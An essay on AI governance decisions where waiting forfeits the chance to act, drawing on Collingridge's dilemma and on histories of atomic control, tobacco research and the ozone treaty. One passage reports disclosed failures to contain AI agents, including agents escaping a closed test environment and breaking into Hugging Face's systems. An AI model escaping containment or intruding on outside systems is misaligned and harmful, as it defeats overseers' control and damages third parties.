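# AI choices where waiting forfeits the option to act

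## What it means to lose an option by waiting

An *expiring option* is an action that someone can take now but may find impossible, or much harder, later. Governments and companies often hear that they should wait until they know more about a new technology, and for most decisions this advice is sound. A regulator who waits a year before writing a rule can usually still write it, and may write a better one. But artificial intelligence (AI) has several possible expiring options: engineers may have to put controls into chips before the chips are sold, rules about publishing a model have to come before its publication, and rival states may be willing to sign some agreements only while neither is far ahead.

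The usual advice to wait for more information can fail when waiting removes the option to act on it, as home insurance shows. A householder who puts off buying a policy keeps her money and her choice of insurer, and hopes to learn whether her house is likely to burn. But an insurer will sell her a policy only while neither of them knows the answer. Once she sees smoke, no company will insure her. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses this example to argue for preparing early for a period in which AI systems rapidly speed up their own improvement. Little would be lost by much of this preparation if that period never comes, and certainty that it is coming would arrive too late to help. The comparison slightly overstates the case for early action. An insurance premium is small and known in advance, and the buyer can stop paying it, but a law made too early may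 have none of these advantages.

Waiting can still have value. *Option value* is the value of keeping a choice open until more is known, and economists have had methods for calculating it since the 1970s. But waiting preserves that value only if the choice is still available afterward.

### Impossible, dearer, or only out of favour

Losing an option by waiting may mean that the action becomes impossible. A homeowner, for example, cannot buy insurance against last night's fire at any price. Such an action has to be taken before the deadline, because no later effort can make up for missing it.

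Far more often, waiting leaves the option open but makes it more expensive. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, observes that societies put millions of dirty cars on the road before they began to clean them up. The article counts this as a qualified success. Those who wanted controls often lost the first round or two, then won as the growing number of vehicles made the harm harder to deny and engineers showed that remedies worked. But this depends on nature being forgiving in the meantime. If an ecosystem collapses while people are still arguing, the remedy may come too late.

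An option can also fall out of political favour without being lost. Under President Biden, the US Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a rule that would have made companies building the most advanced AI systems report their safety test results and security measures to the government. The government dropped the proposal after President Trump revoked the executive order behind it. In April, Winter and Bullock (2026) wrote in *Radical Optionality*, an essay from the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), that his administration was unlikely to replace it. By late August, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute had disclosed serious failures to contain AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision. In one case, OpenAI's agents escaped a closed test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On 24 August, LawAI and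 a Washington think tank held an event on how policymakers might respond, with a member of Congress as keynote speaker.

By the end of the summer, people had less reason to declare federal reporting rules dead than they had in the spring, but an event does not guarantee a rule, and renewed attention may fade again. The reopened chance to regulate may also be worse than the earlier one. Winter and Bullock expect an unprepared government, once frightened, to regulate clumsily and too harshly, or to burden industry without protecting the public.

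When a late remedy is possible but more expensive, a government can weigh the extra expense and the interim harm against what it will learn by waiting. When no late remedy exists, it cannot make that comparison. However, a government that wrongly believes it is about to lose the option to act may rush through a rule that it could have written better in a year.

### How options expire

Disputes about expiring options in AI mostly concern model weights, open-weight models, frontier models and AI chips. A model's *weights* are the numbers, set during training, that make it work. Anyone who has the files containing them and enough computing power can run the model. An *open-weight model* is one whose weights anyone can download, run and alter, whereas the developer of a closed model keeps the files and sells access. A *frontier model* is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. *AI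 chips* are processors designed for the many simultaneous calculations needed to train and run such models. Large data centres hold many thousands of these chips.

A developer loses options when copies of its model spread beyond its control. Once strangers have downloaded the weights, the developer cannot delete their copies or restore a safeguard they have removed.

Options also expire as an *installed base*, meaning the devices, programs or systems already in use, grows without a feature that someone later wants. A new rule or design does not change the installed base by itself. If a law required every new AI chip to report its location, the chips already in data centres would keep working as before unless engineers found a *retrofit*, a way to add the feature to existing chips.

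*Entrenchment* happens more slowly, as people develop interests, habits and investments that make a technology hard to change. This is partly self-interest, but *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) describes a second cause, which is that mature technologies depend on one another, so changing one means changing many. When the chemist Arie Haagen-Smit traced Los Angeles smog to car exhaust in the 1950s, an industry and a way of living already depended on the car as it was.

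Finally, a shift in power can end one side's willingness to agree. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) gives a worked example in which the United States and China would both accept an equal division of future resources only while each had between roughly an 8 and a 92 per cent chance of overpowering the other. A state more confident of winning than that would have little reason to share. The figures depend on assumptions about how much each side dislikes risk, and the example does not cover whether either would keep the bargain.

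These processes run at different speeds. Copying can eliminate the option to act in an afternoon. Unprotected devices and vested interests usually make acting harder over years, and it may become easier again when owners replace old equipment. The timing of a shift in power is the hardest to determine, because two governments may disagree about which of them is ahead.

### Collingridge's dilemma

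David Collingridge, a British scholar of science and technology, gave the best-known statement of the problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). He argued that to avoid a technology's harms, people must know about them and be able to change the technology. Early on, people can change it but know too little about its effects to justify doing so. By the time the effects are plain, control has become, in his words, "costly and slow". His example was the car. In 1908, its design or use would have been easy to change, but nobody could have foreseen the air pollution or the trouble with lead in petrol. Later generations could see these effects but found the car very hard to change.

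"Costly and slow" describes an option that has become harder to use but is still available. Collingridge added that control is often impossible, but the dilemma does not prove that every late attempt will fail. *Social Control of Technological Risks* finds that the record of the following decades refutes that reading.

Collingridge thought people could respond to the dilemma, and the rest of his work is largely about remedies. Genus and Stirling (2018), in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, find that writers on responsible innovation cite the dilemma often but engage much less with that other work. He wanted decision-makers to prefer technologies whose mistakes they could discover quickly and correct cheaply, which favoured many small units over a few huge ones. He distrusted projects with long lead times, heavy capital costs and specialised infrastructure, such as nuclear power stations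 and the US space shuttle, because so much money had already been spent by the time anyone discovered an error. He too advised people to keep their options open, but he also called time a "powerful closer of options", and his advice was about what to build at the start rather than a recommendation to wait.

Croy agrees that flexibility is important but doubts that Collingridge has shown how to get it. Flexibility costs money, and early in a technology's development nobody can tell how much flexibility is worth paying for. In 1908 no one could have estimated the cost of monitoring exhaust fumes, because no one had thought of monitoring them. Every decision also closes some options and opens others. Judging whether the desirable ones survive takes some ability to predict, which Collingridge had ruled out. Croy replies that knowledge comes by degrees. The consequences of the electric car in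 1990 were uncertain, but much less so than those of the car in 1908.

Anyone who says "act now, or the chance will go" is predicting both the harm and the loss of the chance to act. Someone who knew nothing about either would have no basis for these predictions, so the case for acting early needs some evidence, though it may need much less than proof.

### How fast each side moves

Collingridge did not say how long knowledge or entrenchment would take to arrive. If knowledge arrives in two years and entrenchment in twenty, waiting is sensible, but the order might be reversed. *Social Control of Technological Risks* gives examples in which knowledge comes early because a new machine does harm in a familiar way. The exhaust of a novel engine, for instance, is fairly predictable because the chemistry of combustion is old. Control can also remain strong where knowledge is poor, as in nuclear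 power and civil aviation, which have relatively few sites or standardised designs, competent operators and several layers of protection. In the early 1970s biologists halted the first experiments in splicing genes between organisms while experts assessed the danger, then went ahead under stricter laboratory rules. The article concedes that the good outcome there may have owed something to luck.

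The article places AI among the harder cases, technologies whose single name covers many different activities and risks. AI as a whole therefore has no single deadline, though a decision about a particular chip or file may well have one.

Some evidence suggests that certain AI deadlines are short. According to the Centre for Future Generations' *Beyond the binary*, open-weight models catch up with closed ones in only a few months, while rules on whether and how to release them lag behind. If so, a government that first notices a dangerous ability in a closed model may have only those months before a comparable model is free to download. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) suggests that when harms spread from one system to the next, the case for intervening may weaken over time even as information improves, because intervention no longer works. The paper argues by analogy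 with other complex systems that this could apply to AI, and does not claim to have measured it.

There are reasons to expect control to last longer in other areas. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026), a review of a book on global AI governance, agrees with the book that AI mostly speeds up and transforms activities that already fall under some jurisdiction. Existing jurisdictions covered far less of what space travel and the early Internet made possible. A court or regulator with authority over a hospital or bank keeps that authority when the institution starts using AI.

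Acting early also carries risks, because rules can quickly become outdated. Winter and Bullock give the example of SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that would have covered only models costing more than $100 million to train. The governor vetoed it. Within months, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model after apparently spending less than $6 million on the final training run of the base model it was built on. That figure excludes earlier experiments, so the two amounts are not strictly comparable, but a threshold fixed in statute would still have become outdated. Regulatory regimes are also hard to change once they are in place, so acting early can remove options too.

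Winter and Bullock propose that the government hold back on heavy regulation while building up its ability to regulate. Recruiting experts, setting up secure testing and drafting lawful powers take years, so an agency that starts when the danger is unmistakable will probably finish too late for a measured response. Their argument assumes a real possibility, within ten years, of AI that changes society as much as the industrial revolution did, an assumption they leave others to defend. The point about lead times holds under a weaker assumption. A government that does nothing in order to keep its options open may lose the practical ability to act, even if it still has the legal right.

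### Five questions to put to every case

Whether an option is expiring is partly a factual question, and the answer depends on details that people tend to leave out when they speak generally about having limited time to act.

1. What could anyone have done? The action has to be specific, and some person or body must have been able to take it. "Regulate AI" is too vague to expire.
2. Until when? The limit may be a date or an event, such as the first download of a file or the sale of a chip.
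3. What did people know at the time? Later knowledge makes old decisions look easier than they were. The question also catches *disguised inaction*, a call for more evidence that names no evidence, no date and no action that would follow.
4. What ended the chance? Spreading copies, an installed base, entrenched interests and a shift in power each call for a different response, and a mere loss of political interest may reverse itself.
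5. What did it cost to get the chance back? The bill includes the harm done in the meantime as well as the price of the late remedy. If the cost was close to nothing, the option had not expired.

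## 1945 to 1949: the attempt to put atomic energy under international control

In 1945 only the United States had atomic bombs. It could offer to give up that lead in return for a system that stopped every country, including the Soviet Union, from building the weapon. The offer would be worth less once the Soviet Union had its own bomb, which it did by 1949. Delay may have lost a chance for agreement before Hiroshima. It is much harder to show that delay caused the failure of the negotiations that followed, although people often describe it that way.

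### Warnings before and after Hiroshima

The Danish physicist Niels Bohr was the first to raise the idea of international control. He met Winston Churchill in May 1944 and President Roosevelt in August, and urged both to tell the Soviet Union, then their ally, about the bomb project and to open talks on controlling atomic energy. In a memorandum for Roosevelt, he predicted an arms race after the war and called for a complete exchange of information, cooperation among scientists and some "guarantee of common security". Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, point out that he gave no details of how control would operate. He did not discuss inspection, raw materials, existing weapons or the order in which countries would take each step. Bohr left his meeting with Roosevelt thinking he had impressed the president, who mainly saw him as a possible security risk.

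A month later Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who directed much of America's wartime science, sent Secretary of War Henry Stimson a memorandum. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* records their estimate that the American and British lead would last three or four years at most. They recommended sharing basic science with all countries and setting up international inspections. The government had a fairly accurate estimate of its deadline almost a year before it used the bomb.

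In June 1945 a committee of project scientists in Chicago, chaired by the physicist James Franck, gave the government another reason to act before using the weapon. The Franck Report argued that a surprise attack on Japan would start an arms race and destroy the trust that an agreement would need. It proposed first demonstrating the bomb to international observers in an uninhabited place, but the government did not do so. At the Potsdam conference in July, President Truman, who had succeeded Roosevelt in April, avoided telling Stalin plainly about the bomb. On 6 August an American aircraft destroyed Hiroshima, which ended the option of telling the Soviet Union beforehand.

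Stimson had set out the problem of post-war control for Truman in April, but officials did little serious work on it until after Hiroshima. Few of them knew the bomb existed, and those who did were busy ending the war and planning the peace. On 11 September Stimson sent Truman a memorandum recommending a direct approach to Moscow. He had in mind a simple covenant among the great powers not to use atomic energy for military purposes, and he proposed no safeguards or penalties. When the government's senior members discussed the memorandum later that month, some thought he wanted to give the Soviets the bomb.

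James Byrnes, the Secretary of State, at first hoped the bomb would help him negotiate with the Soviets. He turned to cooperation when it did not. In December 1945 he met the British and Soviet foreign ministers in Moscow, and Stalin agreed to a United Nations commission on atomic energy. The UN General Assembly created the commission in January 1946.

### A plan for international ownership

The United States now needed a proposal. Byrnes appointed a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson, which handed the work to five consultants. David Lilienthal, who had run a large public power authority, chaired them, and the physicist Robert Oppenheimer was the most influential scientist among them. *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946) set out what became known as the Acheson-Lilienthal plan. The consultants finished it in under eight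 weeks, explaining that a workable plan was needed before the arms race "attains such momentum that it cannot be stopped".

The consultants unanimously concluded that a treaty banning atomic weapons, enforced by inspectors, would fail, though they had begun with that idea and most people favoured it. Peaceful and military programmes use largely the same mines, plants and materials, so inspectors would have to judge how each government intended to use them. By one estimate, a single plant for separating the explosive form of uranium would need 300 inspectors, who would have to check individual workers as well as instruments and accounts. Few good scientists would want such a job. Inspectors who did no research would also soon fall behind, and could not look for a factory that worked on a principle they had never heard of.

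The consultants proposed moving all dangerous atomic work from nations to a new international body, the Atomic Development Authority. They called an activity dangerous if it helped to solve any of the three main problems in making a bomb, which were obtaining the raw materials, producing enough plutonium or uranium-235 (the explosive ingredients), and turning these into a weapon. The Authority would own or control the world's uranium and thorium, run the mines, refineries, separation plants and large reactors, and carry out all research on atomic explosives. Governments and private companies could still use radioactive materials in medicine and research, run small research reactors and, under licence, operate some power reactors.

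Under the consultants' plan, a government that opened a uranium mine would break the rules, whatever it said the mine was for. Other countries would be warned before anyone had built a bomb, or even a reactor. Under a treaty that relied on inspection, the mine would be legal, and inspectors would have to find out where the ore was going. Controlling the mines was manageable because uranium was the only natural material that could sustain a chain reaction. The consultants noted that the problem would have been vastly harder if ordinary clay or iron had worked as well.

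The consultants also considered what would happen if a country seized the Authority's plants on its territory. They recognized that United Nations guards could not hold off the host country's army, so the Authority would spread its plants and stockpiles among countries so that none had a marked advantage. A seizure would be an unmistakable sign of warlike intent, and other countries would have similar plants within their own borders and could respond.

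The weakest technical part of the plan was "denaturing", which meant mixing other material into reactor fuel so that it could not readily be made into a bomb. The consultants relied on this when they classed some power reactors as safe. They admitted that a country could remove the added material with enough effort, and estimated that it might take two or three years to get a few bombs from a diverted reactor load. Other scientists objected as soon as the plan was public. By 9 April, according to the US State Department's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946), General Leslie Groves, the head of the wartime bomb project, had gathered a group of the project's leading scientists to assess the method. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that denaturing has not lived up to the hopes for it, and that experts could plausibly have foreseen this at the time.

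The consultants left open when the United States would stop making bombs or hand over its plants. They thought diplomats could settle the timing later, because it might decide whether other countries accepted the plan but would not affect whether the plan worked.

### Baruch's version and Gromyko's reply

Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, to present the American proposal, largely because Congress trusted him. Baruch knew little about atomic energy and did not want simply to present other people's work. He kept the international authority but gave private industry a larger part in mining and refining. He also wanted violations punished, whereas the consultants had relied mainly on early warning and on cooperation between the United States and the Soviet Union.

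In *The Baruch Plan*, his speech to the UN commission on 14 June 1946, Baruch (1946) called for "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" of any country that broke the agreement. He estimated that a country could have a bomb within 12 months of seizing one of the Authority's plants, or sooner if it had prepared in secret. That left little time for debate, but the UN Charter allowed any of five great powers, including the United States and the Soviet Union, to veto a penalty in the Security Council. Baruch therefore insisted that no country should be able to use its veto to protect itself after breaking the atomic agreement.

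The veto dominated the public argument, although it probably mattered little. Acheson and the columnist Walter Lippmann pointed out that if a great power broke the treaty, the UN would be in crisis and a voting rule would not help. Henry Wallace, the Secretary of Commerce, observed that other countries could then take any action, including war, without the Security Council's approval. But Baruch had left himself little room to compromise by telling the American public that the veto issue was essential.

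Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, replied on 19 June with a plan that began with disarmament. In the agreement described in *Russian Views on Atomic Energy*, a press report from that month, countries would outlaw the production and use of atomic weapons, destroy existing stocks within three months, and pass laws within six months setting severe penalties for violations. Two committees under the Security Council would handle the exchange of information and see that countries kept the agreement, and the veto would remain. Critics said this left each country to punish itself. According to the newspaper report *Atomic Energy*, Gromyko answered in late July that the Security Council could also impose sanctions. He added that the Americans greatly exaggerated the value of inspection, and that only cooperation among nations could guarantee control. He did not explain how the Council would impose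 sanctions on a country that could veto them.

### The quarrel over who would go first

The more serious disagreement was about the order of events. Under Baruch's plan, the Authority would begin by surveying the world's uranium and thorium, including the Soviet Union's. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had only when the whole system of control was working. If the arrangement collapsed halfway, the Americans would still have their bombs and would have learned a good deal about Soviet resources. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a hidden American veto. Wallace complained to Truman about it at the time, comparing the talks to a card game. He wrote that the Soviet Union held two cards, American ignorance of its uranium supplies and of its scientific progress, and that the United States was asking to see both before deciding whether to go on playing.

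The sequence of steps Gromyko proposed put the risk on the Americans, who would have had to destroy their bombs within three months, long before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was secretly building its own. Neither government could rely on the other to carry out the later steps once it had gained from the earlier ones, a difficulty political scientists call a commitment problem.

The consultants had assumed that diplomats could settle the timing separately. But even a fairer timetable would have left the problem of inspection. To reassure Washington, inspectors would have needed wide access to Soviet territory, and their findings would have revealed targets for American bombers. Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that any monitoring could have given the United States enough information without the Soviet Union seeing it as an existential threat.

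Relations with the Soviet Union were also getting worse. In the first months of 1946, the public learned of a Soviet spy ring, Soviet troops stayed in Iran past an agreed deadline for leaving, and Churchill gave his "Iron Curtain" speech. By the middle of the year, according to Zaidi and Dafoe, American officials had given up any hope they had for the talks and were continuing them for propaganda. The Soviets also wanted propaganda, along with any technical information they could get.

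At the end of December 1946 the commission adopted a report based on the American approach by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The order of steps was still in dispute that day, according to a news story reproduced in Columbia Journalism School's *1946*. Gromyko again asked for an early ban on atomic weapons, while the majority wanted the ban to be part of a complete treaty on control. The report then went to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union did have a veto, so everyone understood that the abstentions meant refusal. The talks continued without result, and the UN dissolved the commission in 1952.

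### Four years of monopoly

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949, a little over four years after Hiroshima. Zaidi and Dafoe give the following figures for the American stockpile over those four years.

| Date | American atomic bombs | State of the negotiations |
|---|---|---|
| January 1946 | about 7 | The UN creates its atomic energy commission |
| End of 1947 | 13 | A year after the vote, no agreement |
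| 1948 | 50 | Still no agreement |
| 1949 | more than 100 | The Soviet Union tests a bomb |

When Baruch spoke, the United States had only a small number of weapons to give up, along with the plants that made them. Hardly anyone in Washington knew how small the number was. One military plan of January 1946 assumed that the air force could use 196 bombs, and Truman was visibly shocked when Lilienthal told him the real total in 1947. The stockpile was growing quickly by 1948, and after August 1949 an agreement would have had to cover two nuclear powers.

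American officials also misjudged how long their lead would last. An early plan for war with the Soviet Union assumed the monopoly would probably continue until 1956. In 1948 Groves told a popular magazine that the Soviet Union did not have enough precision industry or skilled people to come close to repeating the American achievement. The Acheson-Lilienthal consultants were more cautious. They wrote that the situation would change profoundly within five to twenty years, but even five years was too long an estimate. Officials who believed they had a decade or more saw little reason to make concessions in 1946. They had Bush and Conant's shorter estimate but found Groves's view of Soviet industry more convincing.

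Some people who thought that time was short wanted to attack the Soviet Union before it had the bomb. They included several American generals and, at times, the philosopher Bertrand Russell, who is usually known as a pacifist. A man who heard one of Russell's speeches recalled him saying that the two powers would certainly go to war one day, and that once the Soviet Union had atomic weapons it would be too late to prevent a far worse war than the last. Russell was right that the opportunity would soon disappear, but the war he thought inevitable has not happened. It was also unclear whether an attack would have worked, since the United States had few bombs and did not know where many of the Soviet facilities were. American planners expected the Soviet army to respond by occupying much of Europe.

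### Would an earlier offer have worked?

The blogger Signore Galilei gives a common version of the story in *you need to know about the baruch plan*, a 2026 essay on lessons for AI. He says diplomats haggled until 1949, when the Soviet test ended the chance of a central atomic authority. The timing is accurate, but his account implies that a quicker or better negotiation could have succeeded before the test.

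Historians who have worked with Soviet sources mostly doubt that Stalin would have accepted international control. Zaidi and Dafoe draw on David Holloway, Vladislav Zubok, and Campbell Craig and Sergey Radchenko, who portray Stalin as fully committed to building a bomb after August 1945. He did not seem to fear an arms race, he expected to catch up, and he opposed letting foreign inspectors into the country. The Soviet documents in the University of Maryland's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* show that he and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, followed the UN talks closely without necessarily believing an agreement was possible or even desirable. Forty years later Gromyko said he was certain Stalin would not have given up the project. Gromyko had reasons to defend Soviet policy, but here he was admitting that his own disarmament proposal would not have stopped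 the Soviet bomb.

The case that there was a real opening is stronger for 1944 and early 1945. Historians sympathetic to Bohr, such as Martin Sherwin, have argued that Roosevelt and Churchill had a serious alternative to secrecy. The Soviet Union was still an ally, the United States had not yet shown what the bomb could do to a city, and Stalin sped up his own programme only after the bombing of Japan. But Soviet spies were already reporting on the American project, so telling Stalin about it would have shown some good faith but revealed little. Bohr had also left out inspection, which later proved very difficult.

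It is unclear whether Roosevelt's death also contributed to the failure of international control. Zaidi and Dafoe think he would probably have handled atomic policy differently from Truman, though that does not mean he would have been more generous. Craig and Radchenko believe that Truman began his presidency more willing to cooperate with the Soviet Union than Roosevelt had been at the end of his.

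The evidence about Stalin makes it unlikely that the Americans lost the chance for international control by moving too slowly in 1946. Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined", meaning it had more than enough causes. Nobody can say with much confidence whether an offer in 1944 would have worked, because nobody made Stalin one. Roosevelt and Truman did let one option expire, which was to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb before using it. This would have meant giving up some secrecy and bargaining power, and it might have achieved nothing, but they could not try it after the bomb had been used.

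The Soviet test made abolition less likely, but it also removed one obstacle to an agreement. While only one country had the bomb, any plan required one government to give up a weapon and the other to give up its secrets. Zaidi and Dafoe list a more equal balance of power among the changes that might have made control possible in the 1940s, because two equal sides can more easily make equal concessions. Governments later accepted much more limited forms of control. The International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, applied partial measures against the spread of nuclear weapons but did not own the world's uranium or reactors. In 1972 the two superpowers signed their first agreements to limit strategic arms. By then they were bargaining over thousands of weapons, and France, Britain and China also had the bomb.

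### Zaidi and Dafoe's lessons for AI

Zaidi and Dafoe studied these events to learn how governments might control other powerful technologies, AI in particular. The record supports their finding that proposals which would normally seem extreme can become official policy. The United States government formally offered to hand its most powerful weapon to an international body less than a year after first using it. But they also warn that support for such proposals can be "tenuous and cynical", as it was by the summer of 1946.

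Their warning about secrecy is equally well supported. Because so few people knew about the bomb, almost nobody prepared detailed proposals for controlling it while there was still time to approach the Soviet Union before it was used. Secrecy later kept policymakers from knowing the size of the stockpile. This suggests that a government that discovers a dangerous AI capability in secret may also delay the work needed to control it.

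They argue that technical experts can shape policy if they understand politics, and the record here is mixed. In a few weeks, the Acheson-Lilienthal consultants turned a vague idea into a detailed scheme, which the government adopted as the basis of its offer. But they put too much faith in denaturing, and they left the question on which the two sides could not agree for later negotiation.

Zaidi and Dafoe's least certain conclusion is that better-informed and better-organised policymaking would probably not have secured international control. This fits what historians know about Stalin, but Zaidi and Dafoe acknowledge that it is a single case and that historians have written much less about the Soviet side than the American one. It would be unwise to infer from it that good preparation will not help governments negotiate over AI.

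AI also differs from the atomic case in important ways. The consultants could build their plan around uranium, a scarce material that every bomb programme needed, and states controlled nearly all the work. Private companies lead AI development, more organisations can take part, and Zaidi and Dafoe expect violations to be harder for other countries to detect. They also note that a country gains little from more nuclear weapons once it can be sure of striking back after an attack, but they see no obvious point at which more advanced AI would stop being worth having. If they are right, governments competing over AI cannot count on reaching the kind of balance that eventually made limits on nuclear weapons acceptable.

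## 1950 to 1988: asking for more evidence about tobacco and the ozone layer

Everyone in the 1946 atomic negotiations accepted that the bomb was dangerous, but people doubted the danger of cigarettes in the 1950s and of certain industrial gases in the 1970s, and opponents of restrictions asked for more evidence. Such a request may be sincere and sensible, but American cigarette companies repeated it for nearly twenty years while the case against smoking grew stronger. Governments worried about the ozone layer signed a treaty in 1987 before they had important parts of the causal explanation, which arrived within months.

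### The smoking studies of 1950

Officials in England and Wales recorded 612 deaths from lung cancer in 1922 and 9,287 in 1947. Doll and Hill (1950), in *Smoking and Carcinoma of the Lung*, set out to explain this fifteenfold rise, which some people attributed to better diagnosis or car exhaust. According to *The hazards of smoking and the benefits of cessation*, German studies of 1939 and 1943 had already found that most lung cancer patients smoked, but English-speaking scientists rarely cited them until much later. In Britain, Ernest Kennaway pointed to a link with smoking in 1947. *Medicine and the Public* explains that his work had little influence because few people then accepted a statistical correlation as an explanation of disease.

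*Cigarettes and cancer*, a 1950 editorial in the British Medical Journal, describes a case-control study by Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill, who worked in medical statistics. This kind of study compares the pasts of people who have a disease with those of similar people who do not. Interviewers questioned 2,475 patients, of whom 489 had confirmed lung cancer and another 220 probably had it. They asked whether each patient smoked and how much, and counted anyone who had smoked at least one cigarette a day for a year as a smoker.

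The vast majority of the men with lung cancer smoked, but so did most other men. In 1950, 80 per cent of British men smoked, according to *Sir Richard Doll, epidemiologist* (Kinlen, 2005). The amount people smoked therefore mattered too. Four American groups published similar studies in the same year, and more followed. Doll and Hill (1954) reviewed these studies in *The mortality of doctors in relation to their smoking habits* and found that all of them showed more heavy smokers and fewer non-smokers among lung cancer patients than among other patients.

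A careful reader in 1950 could still have wanted more evidence, because patients might have misremembered how much they had smoked, or some unknown factor might cause both smoking and cancer. The obvious next step was to record the smoking habits of healthy people and wait to see which of them died, and from what causes. Doll and Hill did this with British doctors and published their first results in 1954, so a government that waited for such results would have delayed its decision by about four years.

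### The industry's promise of research

In January 1954, American cigarette companies published an advertisement in newspapers across the country, "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers". They denied that cigarettes had been proved to cause lung cancer and promised to pay for research into smoking and health. *Blowing Smoke*, from the Center for the Study of Tobacco and Society, recounts that the six major manufacturers set up the Tobacco Industry Research Committee that year, and that it offered well-paid work to scientists willing to question the evidence. According to *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature*, John Hill, who ran a large public relations firm, had convinced the companies' chief executives that it was better to fund science than to shun it, and that they could use it to create doubt.

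The companies did not say what result would settle the matter, when they expected it, or what they would do if research showed that cigarettes caused cancer.

As the evidence grew, they continued to say it was not enough. *Employing the Precautionary Principle to Evaluate the Use of E-Cigarettes* quotes the US Surgeon General, Leroy Burney, who in 1957 named excessive smoking as one of the causes of lung cancer. In 1959 he called smoking a principal factor in the increase of the disease. In a memorandum that July, which *The Parrot and the Igloo Notes* reproduces in part, the research committee's publicity consultants advised it to use all possible means to reaffirm that tobacco's role in lung cancer was "not proved".

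Critics could still object that a hidden third factor might explain the link between smoking and lung cancer. *Cigarette Smoking and Lung Cancer* quotes the reply that smokers' extra risk was too large for this explanation. Any such factor would need to be linked to lung cancer at least as strongly as cigarettes were, and nobody had found or even suggested one.

By 1964, when the Surgeon General's office published its first major report on smoking, researchers had completed 25 case-control studies of lung cancer. According to *Two Surgeon General's reports on smoking and cancer*, the combined odds of being a smoker were about 5.4 times as high among people with the disease as among those without it. In seven studies that followed people over time, smokers died of lung cancer at roughly eleven times the rate of non-smokers. The American Tobacco Company had produced two studies that found no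 extra deaths among tobacco workers, but the Surgeon General's committee dismissed them for "major defects". The company had compared its workers with the general population, which includes people too ill to hold a job, and had not recorded which workers smoked.

The companies' own papers suggest that their executives were already convinced that smoking was dangerous. PBS's *Addison Yeaman Memo* describes a July 1963 memo by the chief lawyer of Brown & Williamson, a cigarette manufacturer, as evidence that top executives knew the dangers before the report came out. Six years later, someone at the same company wrote that "Doubt is our product", calling it the best way to compete with the "body of fact" in the public's mind that linked smoking to disease, and a way of "establishing a controversy".

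The 1969 memorandum is limited evidence about the whole industry, because it proposed an advertising campaign for one company, and SourceWatch's *Smoking and Health Proposal* offers only an educated guess at who wrote it. A memorandum from May 1972 reveals more. In it, Fred Panzer, a publicist at the Tobacco Institute, the industry's lobby group, told its president that the industry had relied on a single "holding strategy" for nearly twenty years. SourceWatch quotes him describing this as "creating doubt about the health charge without actually denying it", while encouraging research as the only way to resolve the question. The companies could always ask for another study, so they could continue this strategy whatever scientists found.

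Tobacco companies also influenced the research they paid for. *Lawyer control of the tobacco industry's external research program* (1995) used leaked company documents to examine how industry lawyers helped select scientific projects.

Governments that waited could still act against smoking. Kinlen notes that by 2005 fewer than 30 per cent of British men smoked. In 1950, 80 per cent of men smoked and the habit was already about as entrenched as it could be, so delay probably did little to make later controls harder. But later controls could not help the people who had died in the meantime.

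### The ozone treaty and the missing evidence

Ozone in the upper atmosphere absorbs much of the sun's ultraviolet radiation. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and F. Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were destroying this ozone. Manufacturers used these gases in refrigerators, industrial cleaning and foam because they are stable. That stability also lets them drift upward unchanged until ultraviolet light breaks them apart and frees chlorine. The chlorine isn't used up when it destroys ozone, so one atom can destroy many ozone molecules. For more than a decade, the hypothesis was well supported, but no one had confirmed a case of damage.

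In March 1985, 28 countries agreed to the Vienna Convention. They would share information on CFCs and work together to regulate them if there were clear scientific grounds, according to Earth Magazine's *Benchmarks*. They also authorised the UN's environment programme to start negotiating a treaty with binding limits. Two months later, British scientists reported that a large part of the ozone over Antarctica was disappearing every spring, which hardly anyone had expected. Another report that year, based on satellite data, claimed that ozone was falling by about 1 per cent a year worldwide. In October 1986, NASA and several other agencies formed the Ozone Trends Panel, which involved more than 100 scientists, to check these findings by reanalysing nearly all the measurements.

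Countries began signing the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987, before the panel had finished. The treaty committed them to cut their use of CFCs by roughly half. They knew that human activity was raising the amount of CFCs in the air, that theory predicted some loss of ozone, and that there was a hole over Antarctica. But they had not established what caused the hole, or whether ozone had declined over the rest of the world.

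Much of this became clear over the next eight months. An expedition to Antarctica was already under way when governments met in Montreal. According to NJIT's *Additional Dates of Interest*, the expedition's findings in October pointed to chlorine chemicals as the main cause of the hole, and a scientific conference confirmed them in November. In March 1988 the Ozone Trends Panel announced that ozone had fallen by 1.7 to 3 per cent between 1969 and 1986 over a broad band of the Northern Hemisphere. In May the Antarctic researchers met in Colorado to present their full data, which *Ozone Depletion at the Poles* says left "no doubt" that CFCs were primarily responsible for the hole.

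The panel also concluded that one of the alarming reports from 1985 was wrong. The report had greatly exaggerated the worldwide ozone loss because researchers had misjudged how fast part of the satellite instruments was deteriorating in orbit. The panel was still cautious about the smaller northern loss it had confirmed, writing that this might be due "wholly, or in part" to CFCs and other gases.

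Governments signed the Protocol a few weeks before the expedition's results were available, but signing early had little downside. The Protocol would not take effect until January 1989, so they had more than a year to learn more before it required any cuts. They had also agreed to base later decisions on scientific assessments, and NOAA, the US agency for the oceans and atmosphere, lists assessments for 1988, 1989, 1991 and 1994. If the expedition had found that CFCs were not destroying ozone, the parties could have relaxed the limits.

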